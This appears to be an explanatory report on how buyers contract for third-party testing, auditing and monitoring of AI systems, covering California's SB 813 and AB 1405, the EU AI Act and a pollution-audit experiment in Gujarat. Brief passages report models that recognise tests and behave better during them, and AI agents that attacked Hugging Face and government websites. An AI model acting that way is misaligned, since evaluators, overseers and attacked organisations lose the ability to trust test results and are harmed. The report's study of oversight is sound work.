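# Contracting for third-party oversight of AI systems: measured outcomes, required practices, information and authority

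## What a buyer of AI oversight is buying

Third-party oversight of artificial intelligence is the testing, auditing or monitoring of an AI system by an organisation outside the company that builds or runs it. Companies in other industries have long paid outside accountants to check their accounts and laboratories to test their products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems still receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than corporate accounts or consumer products, although billions of people depend on decisions that AI systems inform. Demand for third-party oversight rose steeply in 2026, and buyers now contract for a service with few settled standards.

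### The parties

An oversight arrangement has up to four parties. The overseen firm develops or runs the AI system. The overseer examines the system or the way the firm handles it. The buyer commissions the work and usually pays for it. A government may set the rules, license overseers or act as a buyer.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system that summarises patients' records, and hires a laboratory to test the system before signing with the developer. The hospital is the buyer of oversight, the laboratory is the overseer, and the developer is the overseen firm. If the developer had hired the laboratory to run the same tests before release, the developer would have been both the buyer and the overseen firm. The laboratory would then have depended on the developer for its fee and next contract, even though it might have had to criticise the developer's product.

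Large developers commonly buy tests in this second way. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the assessor is called "Supplier". The assessor must treat its own work product as confidential and get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research based on it. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results.

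*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies auditors' older terms for these positions to AI. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, examines the product, typically to check that it meets the contract. A third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose, usually against existing standards. By these definitions, the hospital's laboratory performs a second-party audit and the developer's laboratory a third-party one, even though only the developer's laboratory is paid by the developer. Raji and colleagues recognized this problem. Their example of a third-party audit is the 2018 study of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, for which Facebook itself engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility. A buyer offered a "third-party" audit therefore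 still has to ask who chose the auditor and who paid.

### Four services

The most familiar service is testing a model. Testers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, either to learn what it can do or to look for bad behaviour (WFAE, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). OpenAI buys this service in several forms. Outside laboratories run their own tests on early versions of a model, for instance to measure its skill at cyberattacks. Specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and score how much it would help them, compared with a novice. Where outsiders lack the equipment to repeat an experiment, they review OpenAI's method instead. They did this for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters OpenAI released for anyone to modify, because estimating what a malicious user could make it do took large-scale training runs.

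A test measures a model under specific conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told WFAE that results are hard to extend beyond those conditions.

An audit of safety practices examines the whole company. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from software, computing hardware and governance together, and that harm can occur even when a company never releases a model. No test of the model would reveal whether a thief could copy it from the developer's servers, or whether managers overrode a warning from their own staff. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, describes one way to arrange such an assessment. The participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company.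 METR wrote a private report for each developer, then a public report after the developers approved which non-public facts it could disclose. It planned to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of when the developers released models.

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced an arrangement with the consulting firm, describes access comparable to an employee's: evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to staff. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and practitioners, calls for a similarly wide remit that covers AI systems, significant incidents of harm, and the company's practices in training, deployment and oversight. An embedded evaluator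 may therefore both test models and audit practices. Embedding gives the buyer an evaluator who is present while the developer is still making its decisions, but it reduces independence and confidentiality, and the parties have to negotiate by how much.

Monitoring a deployed system serves a different buyer, often the customer. The hospital might pay a monitoring company to compare a sample of summaries with the original records every week. Brundage and colleagues say monitoring should continue after a good test because developers adjust models and the software around them, users change their habits, and a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Unlike a pre-release tester, the customer's monitor sees the system in real use, but it doesn't see the developer's training runs or what happens at other hospitals.

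### Two sets of obligations

The overseer owes the buyer a service, but hiring an overseer does not transfer the overseen firm's duty to provide the public with a system that does not cause unacceptable harm. Anthropic acknowledged this when it announced the Accenture partnership, saying that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility".

A contract or law can state either obligation as a measured outcome or a required practice. A measured outcome is a quantity used to judge performance. A required practice is a step that someone must carry out, whatever the result. The hospital case gives an example of each combination, with invented numbers.

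| | Measured outcome | Required practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the overseer owes the buyer | The laboratory finds at least 16 of 20 faults that the buyer planted in the system | The laboratory tests for 20 business days and tries every attack on an agreed list |
| What the overseen firm owes the public | Fewer than 1 summary in 10,000 omits a recorded drug allergy | The developer tests each new version before release and keeps the results |

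Success in one row does not guarantee success in another. A laboratory may fulfil its contract by working its 20 days, trying every attack and delivering a perfect record of both, while the developer releases to the public a dangerous version that omits allergies from one summary in a hundred.

An overseer's output is also distinct from an outcome in the world. Reports and lists of faults are outputs. Even the 16 planted faults in the table measure only how well the laboratory searches, not whether any patient is safer. Suppose a system contains ten serious faults. One laboratory finds six, and the developer repairs three before release, leaving seven. A better laboratory finds nine, but the developer is in a hurry and repairs two, leaving eight. The hospital gets a worse system in the second case, even though the second laboratory's detection rate (the probability that an overseer finds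 a fault that is present) is 90 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the first.

How a company responds to assessors' findings therefore matters as much as the search for problems. For gpt-oss, OpenAI changed its testing process on the assessors' advice, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Companies need not do this, and Raji and colleagues warn that they can ignore an audit or use it as advertising. For example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's test method while facing lawsuits over how it had collected the faces. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as Broadband Breakfast reported in *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits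 That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). An earlier paper, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), also tied the value of audits to whether failing one has meaningful consequences.

### Hidden effort and unverifiable quality

Economists analyse this kind of arrangement with the principal-agent model, in which a principal pays an agent to perform a task. *An Economist Explains the Work of This Year's Winners* (Derasat, 2016), on the Nobel prize awarded to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström for their work on contracts, notes that the agent can hide how hard they work or how well qualified they are. AI oversight involves two principal-agent pairs. In one, the buyer is the principal and the overseer is the agent. In the other, the public, usually acting through a government, is the principal and the overseen firm is the agent. A developer that buys its own oversight is in both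 pairs, because it answers to the public for safety and also employs the overseer whose word the public relies on.

Moral hazard is the temptation to take less care when others cannot see the effort and bear much of the resulting harm. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2016) explained it with the example of car insurance: a driver with full cover may become more careless, so insurers make the driver bear part of each loss. An overseer on a fixed fee faces the same temptation, because it earns as much for running a routine script as for searching inventively, and the system's users suffer from whatever the overseer misses.

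Buyers can measure the time an evaluator spends on a model more easily than the care it takes, but outsiders often cannot find out even the time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model and received four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, 20 or more are often necessary. The public knows SecureBio's figures, which WFAE reported, because the non-profit chose to disclose them.

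Buyers would worry less about hidden effort if they could judge the finished work. For some services, which economists call credence goods, they cannot. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) starts with a car owner who lets a mechanic decide which repair the car needs. The mechanic can do too little, do more than the car needs, or do a cheap repair and charge for an expensive one. The paper cites a survey for the US Department of Transportation that classed more than half of car repairs as unnecessary.

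Each of the three has a counterpart in oversight. An overseer can test too little, sell unnecessary tests, or charge for senior experts' time when software did the work.

The car owner can ask for the replaced part, which verifies what the mechanic did, or pay only if the car runs, which makes the mechanic liable for the result. Asking for the part resembles a required practice, and paying only if the car runs resembles a measured outcome. Neither defence fully protects the owner. A mechanic who must hand over the old part can still replace a part that was sound, and one who is paid only if the car runs can make a minor repair and charge for a major one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can keep experts honest when at least one of these defences works, customers are alike, and it is much cheaper to have one expert both diagnose and repair.

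Oversight is a harder case than car repair. A car owner at least learns whether the car runs, but the buyer of a clean report learns only that the overseer found nothing, which could mean that the system is safe or that the overseer was careless. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also leave out the effort that diagnosis takes, and diagnosis is what a buyer of oversight is paying for. *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) models experts whose diagnoses take effort that customers can't observe. It finds that price competition discourages this effort even when customers can collect several opinions. A buyer who takes the lowest bid for a safety test should therefore expect a less thorough search.

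How far a buyer can trust a clean report depends on how many faults the overseer detects. Suppose that 50 of every 100 systems sent for testing have a serious fault, and that overseers never report a fault that isn't there. A careful overseer that detects 90 per cent of faults clears the 50 sound systems and 5 faulty ones, so about 9 per cent of its clean reports are wrong (5 of 55). A careless overseer that detects 30 per cent clears the same 50 sound systems and 35 faulty ones, so about 41 per cent of its clean reports are wrong (35 of 85). The two overseers' clean reports may read alike. The careless overseer also clears 85 systems in every 100, compared with 55 for the careful one, which makes it attractive to a developer in a hurry to release.

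Later events correct the buyer's impression slowly, because a missed fault may surface only after months, or never. A fault that does surface is evidence of carelessness, since the careless overseer in this example misses seven times as many faults as the diligent one. But a single miss proves little, because even the diligent overseer misses one fault in ten. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them, in which case a diligent overseer may find nothing because the available methods cannot reveal the fault.

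Even a candid report can be hard to grade. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated significantly below a human researcher's. This disclosure let readers discount the findings. Financial auditing has far more practice, yet Christensen (2016) described regulators, investors and researchers as still debating how to define and measure audit quality.

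### How demand grew

In 2020, outside audits of AI were mostly a proposal. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended them but acknowledged that the field had no established techniques. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. A Japanese study group reported in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) that companies showed little demand for audits. The group said audits were expensive and that it had found no binding rule in Japan requiring them. By July 2025, OpenAI had given the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI developers, a list of outside testers for its o3 model: the American and British government safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

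The incidents of summer 2026 changed how much oversight buyers wanted and what kind. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked business and government websites while developers were testing the agents' ability to hack, as Jefferson Public Radio reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Further admissions followed the Hugging Face attack, including one about a breach of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Within weeks, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Six technology companies then accepted outside assessment in the voluntary White House Accord, California passed laws on overseers, and in November OpenAI signed with four assessors.

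The incidents sped up a move towards testing before release that had already begun. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind those laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that lawmakers had been converging on such tests for several years. She also warned that a company may commission tests to reassure the public without sincerely wanting to find problems, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology is less confident. He and his colleagues concluded that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment to satisfy a law.

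## What laws and public commitments require

The laws California passed in September 2026, including Bauer-Kahan's, regulate those who sell oversight but do not require developers to buy it. They fall short of the strong legal requirements that she hoped would stop companies from commissioning tests merely to reassure the public. They resemble parts of a more demanding design that had been circulating since 2019.

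### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that governments require companies to buy regulation from private organisations, which the government would license and check. They first circulated the paper in December 2019, when Jack Clark worked at OpenAI and Gillian Hadfield was at the University of Toronto. Hadfield and Clark (2026) set out a fuller version in *Regulatory Markets*. By then Clark worked at Anthropic, one of the companies that such a scheme would regulate.

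Hadfield and Clark start from two weaknesses in how governments regulate AI. Legislators and civil servants can't turn general aims into technical requirements quickly enough, so they leave the details to standards bodies, which end up settling political questions. One international standards document, for instance, lists statistical measures of bias in AI systems, whereas elsewhere in the economy, what counts as discrimination is decided by judges, juries and specialised regulators, who ultimately answer to the public.

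In a regulatory market, the government decides the aim and private regulators find the method. It works in five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a ceiling on the crash rate of self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private organisations, for-profit or non-profit, apply for a licence. The government evaluates whether each applicant's methods can achieve the outcome, and licenses several.
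3. Every company in the regulated industry must sign a contract with a licensed regulator. It chooses which one, and it may switch.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients and monitors them. The contract gives it part of its authority, and the government can authorise it to collect fines.
5. The government keeps auditing the results. It can suspend a regulator's licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

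A private regulator of self-driving cars might demand data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot behaviour that makes crashes more likely. It could then require the manufacturer to reassess the risk. The government would track crashes and work out whether one regulator's clients had too many, without needing to approve the regulator's technique in detail.

Such a regulator has more power than the laboratories and auditors that developers hire today, because it can tell its client what to do. The scheme also differs from ordinary performance-based regulation, in which the government sets an outcome and each company decides how to achieve it. In self-regulation, a company or its industry also chooses the outcome.

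Hadfield and Clark expect competition to draw money and talent into new tools for regulating AI, which they doubt the public sector would build. They want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, since every licensed regulator has to achieve the same outcome. For this to work, the government's threat to revoke licences has to be believable. A government would hesitate to close the only regulator that half an industry used, so the market has to support several, and companies have to be able to switch easily. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments might cap each regulator's market share.

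### A licence to test for biological misuse

Their most detailed AI example is about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can be made to do. The government aims to reduce the risk that someone uses an advanced model to make a biological weapon.

The government first announces the date it expects to license testing companies and a later deadline for every developer of such a model to have a paid contract with one. Developers that publish their models' parameters must comply too. The government then appoints a group of experts to decide who gets a licence.

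The experts begin with a general principle, because nobody yet knows how to specify the risk precisely. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a testing company's work should justify "high confidence" in a model's resistance to the best available attacks. These attacks would help people outside governments produce the agents on the US Centers for Disease Control's bioterrorism lists. The experts decide what counts as high confidence. They give early guidance to likely applicants, judge the first applications, and then re-examine the licensees' technology and performance, perhaps frequently at first. Over time they add requirements or numerical measures.

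Today, a developer that hires a testing laboratory can decide whether the laboratory searched hard enough. Under the proposal, the developer would still choose and pay the laboratory, but the experts would judge the quality of its work and could take away its licence.

### Whether a government can judge the results

A government without the skill to write technical rules may also lack the skill to judge the private regulators who write them. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would have to develop the expertise to evaluate outcomes. They answer the concern in part by arguing that checking a result can be easier than devising a method. For example, an official can count crashes without knowing how to build a safe car. The government could also inspect random samples of a bank's transactions for money laundering, or try to break into drones that a private regulator had approved.

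These checks work best when harm is frequent and visible. Suppose instead that two private regulators each oversee five AI developers. Each developer has a 1 per cent chance a year of contributing to a serious biological attack under the better regulator, and a 2 per cent chance under the worse one. If the risks are independent, the chance that no developer contributes to an attack in five years is 78 per cent under the better regulator and 60 per cent under the worse one. There is a 47 per cent chance that neither regulator has an attack on its record, in which case the government cannot tell from their records which licence to revoke.

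For rare disasters, then, the experts would have to judge the private regulators by their tests, which partly returns the scheme to judging methods, as it was meant to avoid doing. The government could attack a sample of approved models, but it would need testers about as skilled as those it was checking. If it could not tell good testing from bad, companies would be free to choose the cheapest or most lenient licensee. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's finding that price competition discourages careful diagnosis would then apply to private regulators as well.

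In their 2019 paper, Clark and Hadfield examined the credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as examples of the limits of sharing regulation between public and private bodies. They found more hopeful lessons in the private certification of medical devices and the approved regulators of British legal services.

A government can also set numerical targets for a model's behaviour instead of waiting for harm. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard for generative AI that requires developers to have at least 500 test questions their model should refuse to answer and at least 500 it should not refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. An inspector can check both figures quickly, but they only measure answers to test questions. Hadfield and Clark say the standard's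 effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is still unknown.

### California's independent verification organisations

SB 813, which California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, provides for approved private AI auditors but expressly does not require anyone who develops or runs an AI system to hire one. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an independent verification organization (IVO) as an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

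The agency must publish application requirements, criteria for designation, and a procedure for suspending or ending it. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, much as they would in a regulatory market. The agency then considers their expertise, their staff, how they handle conflicts of interest, and whether the company they assess controls them.

The law lets that company pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, but the IVO may not accept terms that make any payment, or its size, depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report. It also seems to rule out a bonus for every fault found, which a buyer might want to offer to encourage the IVO to look for faults.

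California's scheme differs most from Hadfield and Clark's in what the agency must measure. The agency must consider suspending an IVO for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses or failure to follow appropriate standards. It must also consider conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence, which might include a long record of missed faults. But the law sets no detection rate and no limit on harm from the systems an IVO has examined. An IVO's annual report to the agency and the Legislature covers its methods, governance, funding and changes to its application, but not its findings.

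### What became of the liability shield

An earlier version of SB 813 would have given companies a much stronger reason to seek approval. Under the 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", for three years at a time to certify AI models and applications. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of successive versions, a developer facing a claim for personal injury or property damage would have gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if the system was certified by one of these bodies at the time of the injury.

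A rebuttable presumption is something a court accepts until the other side proves otherwise. Suppose the system that summarises hospital records leaves out an allergy, and a patient is hurt and sues. Under the bill, the court would have assumed that a certified developer had been careful unless the patient proved otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2025), used a stronger term, describing the bill as providing "civil immunity". Full immunity would have defeated the claim whatever the patient could prove.

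SB 813 became law without the presumption. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version amended on 5 January 2026, in which a new state commission and IVOs replaced the earlier bodies. Legislators removed the presumption in that amendment and later replaced the commission with the Government Operations Agency. Accounts from August 2026 that treat SB 813 as a failed bill are therefore out of date, as are accounts that describe the signed law as a safe harbour.

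The signed law makes an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The developer can show the court that it commissioned the audit, and the court decides how much weight to give that. The audit might also help the patient if its report warned about missing allergies and the developer released the system anyway. A company is not liable merely because it failed to follow one of the standards.

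Without the legal presumption, developers have less reason to hire an IVO, but a careless IVO can also do less damage. If each clean report had served as a certificate, the developer of any faulty system that an overseer cleared would have gone to court with the presumption in its favour. The careless overseer in the earlier example would have provided this protection for seven times as many faulty systems as the careful one.

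### California's register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text.

The ban applies only to covered audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows a safety framework that California requires would probably be conducting a covered audit, but a laboratory that measures how well a model can plan a cyberattack probably would not be if no state requirement is at issue. Legislators had considered a broader version, described in California Assembly's *SB 813*, that also counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The signed SB 813 keeps only the part about compliance.

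AB 1405 regulates the auditor's practices in some detail. An auditor has to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and keep the documents behind its results for at least ten years. Its report must cover:

- the scope, the results and the evidence for them
- each deficiency and, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably address it
- whether the company followed its own safety standards, so far as the audit covers them
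- anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gap in its access or evidence

The last item could prove the most useful, because an evaluator that received less access than agreed, as SecureBio did, would have to disclose the gap if the work were a covered audit and the lost time mattered to the result. But the disclosure would go to the audited company, and the law does not require the auditor to publish the report or send it to the state. A hospital that wants to read its developer's audit therefore needs a contract that entitles it to a copy.

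No clause requires an auditor to show how many faults it finds. Auditors must describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods, but they can avoid this requirement by making no such claims. The agency may investigate reports of misconduct, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Registration is not an endorsement by the state.

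The law also restricts movement between the auditor and the company it audits. A registered auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, in the preceding 12 months, that person worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it. The rule applies to work done before the assignment, although press accounts of it have differed. An engineer who left a developer's safety team in March 2029 could not join an audit of that team's work until March 2030, but a former payroll clerk could join immediately.

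The statute bars individual auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the developer while they take part in its audit, but they may apply as soon as that work ends. Earlier drafts would have barred them from accepting such a job for 12 months afterward, but legislators dropped that clause. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer therefore still has a reason to please it. A buyer who wants a waiting period has to write one into the contract.

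Licensed accountants and their firms can follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead of the equivalent parts of AB 1405, as long as their reports cover the required subjects.

### Earlier deadlines and proposals for mandatory verification

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and to set up the auditor register by 1 December 2027, about a year earlier than the law requires. The order does not change the date of the ban on unregistered audits, so the state could run the register for 13 months before auditors have to join it.

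Newsom also asked for advice on whether to make the voluntary system compulsory. The agency was to consider requiring large developers to have IVOs on site for periodic audits. It was also to consider requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments they already have to file. A third option was a shutdown mechanism for advanced models, with an IVO regularly verifying that it works.

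The resulting report, dated 16 November 2026, comes much closer to a regulatory market. Hadfield was one of its four expert advisers. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests, assess models continually and give regulators their unredacted findings. SB 813 and AB 1405 do not require an overseer to send the state this information.

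The experts also asked the state to consider assigning auditors itself. That would remove the developer's choice of regulator, which Hadfield and Clark's original scheme relies on for competition. The argument for state assignment is that overseers need to stay on good terms with the companies that choose them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to keep AI companies willing to work with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. State assignment would ease that pressure, but the agency would have to judge which auditors were good without seeing which ones customers chose.

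According to CalMatters, the state could revoke the licences of IVOs that lost their independence or technical expertise. Like those in SB 813, these grounds concern the overseer itself rather than the results it achieves. The recommendations bind no one until the Legislature acts, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December.

### European and federal approaches

The European Union's AI Act lets a public authority choose the overseer. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the developer's documents do not settle whether it complies with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this and may demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses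 access risks a fine. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

The Commission does not have to use Article 92, so a developer could go years without such an evaluation. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, provides more regular scrutiny. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate any of their models that pose systemic risk. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. The developer selects the evaluator and must have the evaluation done, so this commitment is a required practice.

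A signatory can rely on the code to show regulators that it meets its duties under the Act. Unlike the protection that California considered, this helps the developer with the regulator but not against an injured patient who sues. The AI Office, a public body, also buys evaluation services itself, and the developer has no say in who wins those contracts.

Hadfield and Clark think the European approach only partly solves the problems they describe. The EU AI Act leaves most technical details to industry standards bodies, although Hadfield and Clark expected the AI Office to help set the requirements for generative AI.

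The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, three weeks after Newsom signed SB 813. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no court can enforce it. According to Random Lengths News, Newsom's office presented the November proposals as a response to a Washington that "leaves AI companies to police themselves".

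A buyer with business elsewhere in the country should also check Illinois's SB 315, Connecticut's pilot, Virginia's study and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress.

### The main rules compared

| Rule | Is outside oversight mandatory? | Who hires and pays? | Outcome or practice? | Legal benefit | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The assessed company may pay, but not according to the results | Practice: the agency considers expertise, methods and independence | A court may weigh the audit as evidence | In force 1 January 2027; criteria due 1 May 2027 |
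| California AB 1405 | No, but covered audits need a registered auditor | Left to the parties, within rules on independence | Practice: independence, records and contents of the report | None | Register due 1 December 2027; ban 1 January 2029 |
| California's November 2026 proposals | Yes, if enacted | Companies would pay; the state might assign the auditor | State standards, which IVOs would turn into tests | Not settled | Needs legislation |
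| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Only when the Commission decides to evaluate | The Commission | The Commission examines compliance and systemic risk | None | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with exceptions | The developer | Practice: an external evaluation | Helps to show compliance with the Act | Since 2025, for developers that sign |
| White House Accord | No | The company | Practice: an external auditor and internal controls | None | September 2026 |

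None of these rules requires an overseer to find a given share of faults or sets a maximum rate of harmful failures for the systems the overseer examines. A buyer who wants either requirement must put it in the contract.

The contract also has to allow for legal requirements that change during its term. Suppose a developer hires an auditor in December 2026 for three years to check the controls California law requires. The auditor can work unregistered until 1 January 2029, when doing so becomes illegal. The agency may also adopt new professional standards in the meantime. The developer can protect itself by requiring the auditor to register before 2029 and meet any new standards, and by keeping the right to end the contract if the state removes the auditor from the register.

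## Choosing who selects and pays the overseer

An oversight contract has to specify who chooses the overseer and who pays it, and these can be different parties. A hospital could choose the laboratory that tests its record-summarising system and require the developer to pay. California's expert advisers similarly asked the state to consider assigning auditors and having the audited companies pay for them.

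Whoever selects the overseer can punish an unwelcome finding by choosing someone else next time, and whoever pays can punish it by stopping payment. The overseen firm can usually also block an examination by refusing access to the system. Five arrangements divide these powers differently.

| Who selects | Who pays | Who can punish an unwelcome finding, and how |
|---|---|---|
| The overseen firm | The overseen firm | The firm can hire a more lenient overseer, withdraw other business or restrict access |
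| The overseen firm | The overseer, from donations or other funds of its own | The firm can refuse access next time; donors can stop giving |
| A customer | The customer | The customer can hire someone else; the developer can refuse access |
| A government | The government | The government can cut the overseer's budget or end its contract; the firm can lobby for either |
| A third body | The overseen firms, through a pool | The third body can stop assigning work to the overseer; the firms can press it to do so or withhold contributions |

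A developer that both selects and pays its overseer has the most control over it, so the "soft pressure" that Saurous of METR described is likely to be strongest here. Suppose a testing laboratory makes $200,000 a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. Even if the developer makes no threats, a critical report that raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points would cost the laboratory $300,000 on average, or a year and a half of profit from that client.

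An overseer that funds its own work has no fee to lose and can decline a job if it dislikes the terms, but it still needs the firm's permission to oversee the firm again.

A customer such as a hospital usually wants to hear about a system's faults before buying it, but perhaps less so after installing it and telling patients about it. The larger problem is that customers may buy too little oversight. Suppose a thorough test costs $300,000 and is worth $50,000 to each of 20 hospitals. The test would be worth $1 million to them together, but no single hospital has a reason to commission it alone.

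A government can pay for a test that no customer would buy alone. But it may dislike the result, for instance because it already uses the system or wants a domestic company to succeed. Public money also doesn't guarantee access to the system, since another government can block it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for the British government, but the Trump administration blocked the transfer of American models to it until October 2026, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

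Under pooled payment, a third body assigns the overseer, and the overseen firm doesn't control who is selected or how they are paid. Researchers tested most of this arrangement with pollution auditors in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire outside auditors. The auditors visit three times a year, measure what the plant releases into air and water, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

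Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

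The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They put 233 plants in a treatment group at random and left 240 under the old system. For the treatment group they changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. This covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
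- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days or so after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

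Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The auditors had reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limits, but only about 56 per cent of the back-check readings were. At least a third of the auditors' passes were therefore wrong (29 of every 85). For airborne particles, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent. Auditors reported 73 per cent of their particle readings as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. Only 19 per cent of the back-check readings fell in that range.

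The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The gap between auditors and back-checks shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting remained, and auditors in the treatment group still reported 39 per cent of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant the researchers had assigned it to than at a plant that had hired it, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

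About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

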